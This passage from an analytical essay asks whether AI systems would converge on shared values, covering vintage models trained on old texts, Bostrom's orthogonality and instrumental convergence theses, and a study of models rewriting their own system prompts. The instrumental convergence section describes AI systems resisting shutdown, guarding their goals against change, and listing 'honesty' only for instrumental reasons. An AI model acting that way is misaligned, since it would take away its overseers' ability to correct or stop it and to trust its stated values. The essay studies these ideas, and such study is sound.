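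The model also had a lot of help. For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who cannot tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model was trained on 22 billion tokens of general text, then on extra physics texts, and then on physics questions and answers. Finally, it was rewarded for reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain the observations. Physicists in 1900 had to discover for themselves which observations were important and whether the old theory was at fault.

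Hla scored each version on a set of such problems. This one scored 0.58, the highest in its training run, but a later version did better. The model card gives no scale, so the score is useful mainly for comparing versions. The improvement is also hard to interpret as rediscovery, because someone who knows modern physics presumably decided which answers to reward. Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence of convergence than Seki's fractions, because nobody in Edo could have coached him to find them.

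The DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy doubts that language models can make such discoveries at all. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that they can generalise from many examples and deduce consequences from premises, but lack a way to invent new premises when data are scarce. On this view, a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the rest. The difficult step is inventing those assumptions, and giving the model the lift experiment completes part of that step for it.

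Hla's results don't settle whether Zahavy is right, because the model was small and weak. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models easy multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Britain, 1837–1899 | 0.3 | 34% |
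| Hla's GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 4 | 77% |

A model that gets most school questions wrong is unlikely to invent relativity, whatever its design. Larger modern systems have done more. In May 2026 one disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Levine and colleagues plan to train a much larger vintage model. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of old text are available, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT.

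A model can also fail to find relativity without finding a rival theory. An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues, also described in Science and Technology Daily, is more interesting for the question of convergence. They trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned from the data, but it ended up with a different law for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. A learner can evidently find regularities in nature without finding the law behind them.

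### Old Chinese and Polish texts

Most vintage models are trained on English texts, but a few draw on other written traditions. Lüshi-1840 is a classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 books selected as older than 1840. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, reports that a first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and so assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corrected collection still contains some later prefaces and notes. Liu warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, but does not measure how often.

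*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives examples from another classical Chinese model. It explained the internet in the language of Qing officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma. Asked whether a cat can be emperor, it answered yes, then discussed children's duties to their parents. The answers make little sense, but they show which ideas were available to the model.

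Polish models allow a rough measurement of the prejudice a model inherits from its training texts. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish, mostly from periodicals, published from 1800 to 1918. When prompted with the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger models continued it as a newspaper column. The middle-sized model used the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the largest wrote what looked like population analysis, with invented numbers that contradicted each other.

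That phrase invites hostility, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that named no group. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced, which suggests a rate of about 1% across all the neutral openings (12.4% × 3/32), although the margin of error is wide with only three cases. Attitudes from the training text can therefore appear rarely in ordinary use but still emerge when someone raises the subject. Five modern language models classified nearly the same set of mentions using Kocur's written definition of prejudice, and the highest resulting rate was 6.3 times the lowest.

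The Polish and Chinese models have not answered the same moral questions, and they may be too small to give meaningful answers. They would also misunderstand some of the questions. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest Polish model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. The models could misinterpret a moral question in the same way if a word like "rights" or "family" meant something different in the old texts.

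### The experiment still missing

A proper test would ask the same questions of fact and value of models trained on texts from two traditions that had no contact. The models would share a design and be trained on equal amounts of text. Researchers would train several models for each tradition, since even two runs on the same text can differ. They would ask each question in the language of the model's training texts and check that it meant the same thing in both languages. The questions of fact should have answers that the texts don't state, such as a sum that nobody had written down. The questions of value should force a choice between two things that both traditions approve of. Confucius's case of the father who stole a sheep would be a poor question, because it would be in the Chinese model's training texts.

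The measure of interest is how much agreement drops between traditions:

drop = agreement within a tradition − agreement between traditions

As a made-up example, suppose models from the same tradition agree on 96% of factual questions and 90% of moral ones, while models from different traditions agree on 91% and 65%. Agreement is then 5 points lower across traditions for facts and 25 points lower for values, which is what we would expect if the argument about AI were right. Similar drops would be evidence against the argument. The same-tradition figures are needed because models from different traditions might agree less about values than facts simply because models answer moral questions more erratically.

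The main obstacle is the lack of text. Kocur cites a common rule that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which talkie matches exactly. Liu's smaller collection, which leaves out books from the Qing dynasty (1644 onward), contains 773 million tokens, enough for about 39 million parameters by this rule. Kocur's model with 107 million parameters wrote grammatical Polish but lost track of a scene within four lines, so a smaller one could hardly weigh a son's duty to his father against his duty to the law. Training repeatedly on the same books helps somewhat. Liu trained the larger model on the full collection almost five times over, but it still scored only 34% on a test of classical Chinese where guessing gives 25%. The questions were in modern Chinese, which put the model at a disadvantage.

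Chinese writers before 1644 weren't isolated from the rest of the Old World either. Buddhism had come from India, and Jesuit missionaries had helped to translate part of Euclid's *Elements* into Chinese by 1607. The Mesoamerican tradition was the most isolated, but only four Maya books survive, too few to train a language model.

Yakura and colleagues propose a different experiment that avoids the shortage of text. Researchers would take two copies of a model with a 1930 cutoff and continue training both on text up to 1950, but remove the Second World War from one copy's text. Much of the war-free text would have to be written for the experiment, since nearly everything from those years mentions the war. Because the copies would otherwise be identical, any moral difference between them would show what the war had changed. Agreement would be less informative, because both copies would have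 trained on the same first 260 billion tokens.

Post-training is another difficulty. A computer can reward correct arithmetic without passing on anyone's culture, but a reward for a good moral answer passes on the values of whoever gives it. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges, which would at least keep those values within the period. Even a perfect version of the experiment would still compare two human traditions, because humans wrote all the texts. If both models said that parents should look after their children, that could be because both sets of authors had children.

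## Whether reasoning and reflection would bring AI systems to agree

Training models on texts from two separate traditions would show what AI systems value after learning from people, but not what they would come to value after thinking about it for a long time. An agent's *reflective values* are the ones it would hold after fuller information and longer reasoning. Two systems could start with different values and still have the same reflective values, and moral realists such as Parfit expect careful thought to lead to this kind of agreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that it would.

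### Intelligence and goals

In 2012 Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (his term for a terminal value). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A system that cared only about making paperclips could have any amount of that skill, however pointless its goal seems to us.

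The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. For example, a thermostat can't value justice because it can't represent the concept, and a system whose only goal was to become less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

One argument for the thesis starts with a program that can accurately answer any question of the form "Which action would produce the most X?" It must be able to answer this for paperclips as well as for human welfare. If engineers connect it to a machine that carries out its answers about paperclips, they have built a capable agent with the goal of making paperclips. A critic has to explain which step is impossible. AlphaGo Zero is a small real example, since the same method would have trained it to lose if the rewards for winning and losing had been swapped.

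However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, and people will build only some of them. A language model learns its abilities and many of its attitudes from the same human writing, so the two may be correlated in practice even though they don't have to be.

### Could a machine discover that its goal is worthless?

A moral realist can object that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker would discover that paperclips don't matter and would stop making them. This objection assumes that there are moral truths, that intelligence is enough to find them, and that finding them would change what the system does. John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom answers critics by supposing that a system's final goals could be overwhelming and stable. Even if every moral belief brings some motivation, a strong enough goal would outweigh it.

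A moral realist may answer that such a system would not be fully rational, because rational agents respond to moral reasons. Bostrom can accept this definition of rationality, but the system would still be better than any human at achieving its goals.

Questioning whether the goals would stay stable is more promising. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that AI systems could change their values in response to philosophical arguments, including unsound ones. Their main example is arguments like Street's, which use the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on them.

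Some philosophers use the argument against only a few values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think that evolution undermines self-interest but leaves impartial concern for everyone intact. Others use it against the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. An AI system could apply the same reasoning to itself, with training in place of evolution. Two systems might then converge by discarding different values and keeping the same remaining ones. But a system that accepted the argument against all its values would have no basis for choosing new ones, and one that rejected it would keep the values it had. So this kind of reflection leads systems to converge only if they find the same arguments convincing.

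Learning more about the world could also change an AI system's values, because the concepts it uses to think about them may be mistaken. Richard Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a range of possible results. At one end, very similar values might end up far apart, depending on how each agent restates them in its new concepts. Suppose two people revere the vital force in living things and then learn that no such force exists. One transfers the reverence to anything that reproduces, including bacteria, and the other to anything that can feel. At the other end, very different values might turn out to concern the same thing, as when people who revere the morning star and people who revere the evening star learn that both are Venus. Ngo associates the second result with moral realism and the first with anti-realism, which he has defended.

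### The same means for different ends

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system that makes paperclips and a system that looks for a cure for malaria would both benefit from more money, more computing power and better plans. Each would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it couldn't pursue its goal once it was off.

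AI systems can prefer the same means and still have incompatible aims. Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker each use a gram of steel per item. Both prefer a rich mine to a poor one, an efficient furnace to a wasteful one and a working machine to a broken one. A researcher who gave them a hundred choices like these would see them agree every time. But they would compete for the steel, because 1,000 tonnes from the mine is enough for a billion paperclips or a billion staples, and each system would regard the other's billion as a complete waste.

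One of the shared intermediate goals, keeping one's final goals unchanged, works against agreement on final goals. An agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would therefore have a reason not to begin a long study of ethics if it expected the study to leave it indifferent to paperclips. Similarly, many parents would refuse a drug that stopped them loving their children, even if it would make them happier.

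The means may also vary more than the thesis suggests. Owen Cotton-Barratt observed in his *Quick takes* (2024) that most possible goals concern how something happens as well as what happens. If there are ten outcomes and five ways to reach each, a goal about outcomes alone assigns ten scores, while a goal that also covers methods assigns fifty. For example, an agent that wanted paperclips made without theft or lies would still have a use for steel but would reject some ways of getting it. Counting possible goals doesn't show which ones developers will produce, but it makes it risky to assume that every capable agent will seek resources by any available means.

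### The convergent morality thesis

In *Moral ~realism* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt argues for convergence in a way that doesn't depend on moral realism. His *convergent morality thesis* is that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds have approximately the same reflective values, and that these match what we would end up thinking was good. He gives this a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, though he says the figure doesn't feel robust.

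Cotton-Barratt's main evidence is how reflection seems to work among people. He says we often reach conclusions by arguments that would have persuaded our former selves. He is also more likely to move toward the views of smart people who have thought about a subject for a long time than they are to move toward his. He finds these intuitions stronger for ethics than for art, but weaker than for mathematics. In a later comment, he added that changing a moral view after hearing an argument can feel like correcting a mathematical error, whereas learning to like avocado doesn't. The feeling is weak evidence, though, because people who convert to opposing religions may all feel that they have corrected a mistake.

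Cotton-Barratt explores how far such reasoning could extend beyond humans by imagining one society whose members deeply value paperclips and another whose members deeply value staples. Both might well work out that stealing should be forbidden and that resources should go where they are most useful, because these rules help a society produce more of anything. Reasoning could then derive part of each society's morality, but not its love of paperclips or staples.

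Human morality could be a similar mixture. Cotton-Barratt thinks that much of it developed because it helped to produce more humans, but that we have already begun to leave that purpose behind. If so, he sees three possible outcomes of further reflection:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each human would end up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans would agree, but we couldn't expect non-human minds to | 15% |
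| Humans would agree with one another and with some non-human minds | 45% |

The middle outcome gets the lowest figure because it requires human minds to be unusually similar in a way that matters for reflection. The other two outcomes need only one pattern that applies to all minds.

The 45% is well below the 75% he gives the thesis as a whole. Part of the difference may come from another route he considers, in which minds that never meet settle on a shared aim by working out what bargain the others would accept. If 45% is the probability of agreement through reflection alone, bargaining would have to succeed in more than half of the remaining cases (30 out of 55) to bring the total to 75%. That seems high for a mechanism he says he doesn't understand well.

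One commenter objected that bargaining isn't convergence, because parties need a bargain only when they still want different things. Cotton-Barratt replied that the two may not be fully separate, since learning what other minds want could affect an agent's own reflection. The objection still matters in practice because a party to a bargain, unlike one that shares the others' values, may abandon it when the others have nothing left to offer.

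Another commenter accepted that humans share some moral assumptions and ways of making progress, but doubted that these are enough to produce convergence. Conformity could also explain the overlap, in which case there would be no reason to expect agreement with societies we have never dealt with. This is close to Galton's problem, that societies which have influenced each other are not independent data points. Lukas Gloor, who wrote a series of posts defending anti-realism, expects some convergence, but considers it almost certainly false that everyone who wanted to do the most good would agree under ideal conditions.

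A more sympathetic commenter pointed out that evolution has produced wings and camera-like eyes several times. These are good examples of attractors, but eyes recur because light behaves the same way everywhere and sight gives animals an advantage. In the imagined societies, a similar pressure favours rules against theft, because theft makes production harder, but no comparable pressure favours making paperclips over making staples.

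### Agreement that may not last

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against expecting convergence. They doubt that most people with power would both come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even in a world with plenty of time, wealth and superintelligent advice.

People today largely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any aim. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure and another thinks it consists of getting what you want. Both will support a cure for malaria. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue each aim more precisely. The first person might then aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second would consider a poor life.

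Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church permitted men to have several wives until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against polygamy after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Developers can put stronger pressure on AI systems, since they can retrain a model whose stated values they dislike.

An optimist can reply that people don't need the same final aims if they can trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the more promising route to a good future. If most people wanted a pleasant life in our own galaxy, and a minority wanted to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the minority could take the other galaxies and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that want to use the same resources for different things. Two groups that each want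 to devote everything to worshipping a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Groups can also use threats instead of offers, such as threatening to harm animals unless someone who cares about animals pays them.

### Beliefs without motives

Even complete agreement about what is right might not lead to the same choices. If Roskies is right that moral judgments need not motivate action, everyone could accept the moral truth and many could still ignore it. Smith holds that moral judgments normally do motivate action. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if he is right, people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. They suggest that some people dislike lectures on giving to charity for this reason.

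This argument assumes that the moral truth would demand a good deal that people don't want, which is plausible but depends on what the truth is. The argument may also apply less to AI systems than to people, because a developer could try to build a system that did whatever it concluded was right. But the system's motive to do so would then come from the developer. Another developer could build a system that reasoned just as well about ethics but used its conclusions only to predict what people would do.

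People may also refuse to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of study, that person might conclude that a partner's interests deserve no special consideration and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would cancel the present because of that possibility.

### Choosing how to reflect

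An agent reflecting on its values has to choose which to revise when two conflict, how much to trust its first intuitions compared with a simple theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from its present values it is willing to go. If there were an objectively correct way to make these choices, agents could in principle find it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it would be odd for an anti-realist to believe there is one, because the usual reasons to doubt objective moral truths apply just as well to an objective method for reaching them.

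Agents who agreed on a method and a theory could still differ in the details. Suppose two of them concluded that they should create as much pleasure as possible. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including some that no one has ever had. Human preferences are not precise enough to settle such questions.

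Realists can reply that different methods often lead to the same result, as when Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus. But they could check their answers by calculating. For moral reflection, the comparable test would be whether agents with different methods reached the same conclusions, and nobody has run that test for nearly as long as such reflection might take.

Superintelligent advisers would help correct the factual mistakes and contradictions that cause some of our present disagreements. Bostrom has compared even celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and better thinkers might make progress where we have not. However, people could choose advisers with different training, as politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook.

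Like Cotton-Barratt, Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence among humans alone is less likely than either almost no convergence or broad convergence that includes aliens and AI systems. If shared human preferences are too vague to make humans converge, something else would have to, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and those arguments should affect other minds too. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with Cotton-Barratt mainly about how likely anything is to have this effect.

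### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreement among people who have reflected very little is weak evidence that they would still agree after longer reflection. They compare this to two people who leave the same spot and are still near each other after 10 metres, whichever way they walk, but would be far apart after 100 miles if their directions differed even slightly. They treat reflection as an at least partly random walk, which makes it possible to calculate how far apart two reflecting agents would get.

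Suppose that two AI systems start at the same point on a line that represents their values. At each step, a new argument moves each system one unit left or right, with equal probability and independently of the other. After n steps, the average square of a system's distance from the start is n, because the squares of the steps add up and the products of different steps average out to zero. The average square of the gap between the two systems is therefore 2n, and its square root gives a typical gap of

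√(2n)

After 1,000 steps, this is √2,000, or about 45 units. The formula is the same in any number of dimensions, as long as each step has length 1 and a random direction.

Now suppose that there is an attractor, and that at each step a system keeps only 90% of its distance from it before the new argument moves it one unit. Once the system has settled into this pattern, its average squared distance v from the attractor stays the same from one step to the next, so

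v = 0.9² × v + 1

which gives v = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. With a common attractor, the average squared gap between the two systems is twice that, or about 10.5, and the typical gap is about 3.2 units. It stays at 3.2 however long they continue.

If each system instead has its own attractor, the gap depends on where the attractors are. In the last column below, the attractors are 20 units apart and both systems start halfway between them.

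| Steps | Typical gap, no attractor | Typical gap, common attractor | Typical gap, separate attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 3.2 | 20.3 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 3.2 | 20.3 |

After ten steps, systems with a common attractor are only slightly closer together than systems with no attractor, so it would be hard to tell which kind we were observing. A better test is to start the systems far apart. If they begin 100 units apart, a common attractor will bring them within about 3 units of each other after 50 steps. With no attractor, they will typically still be about 100 units apart.

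A small gap can also occur without an attractor. If the steps of the two systems have a correlation of r, the average squared gap after n steps is then 2n(1 − r). With r = 0.99, the typical gap after 1,000 steps is only 4.5 units, because both systems respond to nearly every argument in the same way. Shared training could produce such a high correlation. The systems would then stay close whichever way they moved, but a system with different training would probably end up somewhere else.

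Systems can also settle without any attractor. Suppose the first argument moves a system by one unit, the second by half a unit, the third by a third, and so on, perhaps because it considers the most important arguments first. The typical gap between two such systems never exceeds about 1.8 units, however many arguments they consider. They end up close together because they started together and never moved far. So one system settling doesn't show that others would reach the same position.

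Real arguments differ from coin tosses, and a realist would say that good ones move every competent thinker in the same direction. The pull toward the attractor represents that possibility, but the calculation does not show whether good arguments actually have this effect.

### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models revise themselves by rewriting their *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt the draft, abandon it or declare that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model did three runs under each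 of these conditions, for a total of 54. Nearly all runs had a limit of 20 versions.

The models differed greatly in whether they chose to stop.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% |

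Stroganov calls it "convergence" when a single model stops and settles on a prompt, which is different from several models arriving at the same values. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs whose instructions gave no goal, but in only 7 of the 18 whose instructions asked for improvement.

Their stated values were much more alike. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except in GPT-4o, which included it in four. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. Some values were less widely shared. The Claude models and GPT-5.1 often wrote that they should acknowledge uncertainty, while the other three rarely did.

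The three shared values were already in the first prompts the models wrote, so this agreement did not come from reflection. All six models had been post-trained as assistants, which tends to give rival models similar values. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-revision (the sixth was no longer available). Each model's final prompts were closer to its own unrevised answers than to any other model's. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of values, final prompts from the same model overlapped by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.48 for prompts from different models. The models seem to have stayed near their starting points, which were already fairly close together.

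Many of the revisions hardly changed anything, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how much moral reflection took place. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model was still revising. When GPT-4o compared answers from before and after a revision, without knowing which was which, it showed no reliable preference in any of the 20 comparisons. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". In one run, Gemini kept replacing one persona with another. It replaced a Weaver with a Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, but later returned to both.

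The study also measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the models changed only their instructions, not their training. The exact stopping rates are uncertain because each combination of model and instruction had only three runs. A better test of reflection would start with models trained to hold opposed values, let each reflect separately, and measure whether their choices in new dilemmas became more similar.

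Even then, a list of values would not show which ones a model held for their own sake. An AI whose final goal was to make paperclips would still have good reasons to write "honesty" in its own instructions if it depended on suppliers and customers.
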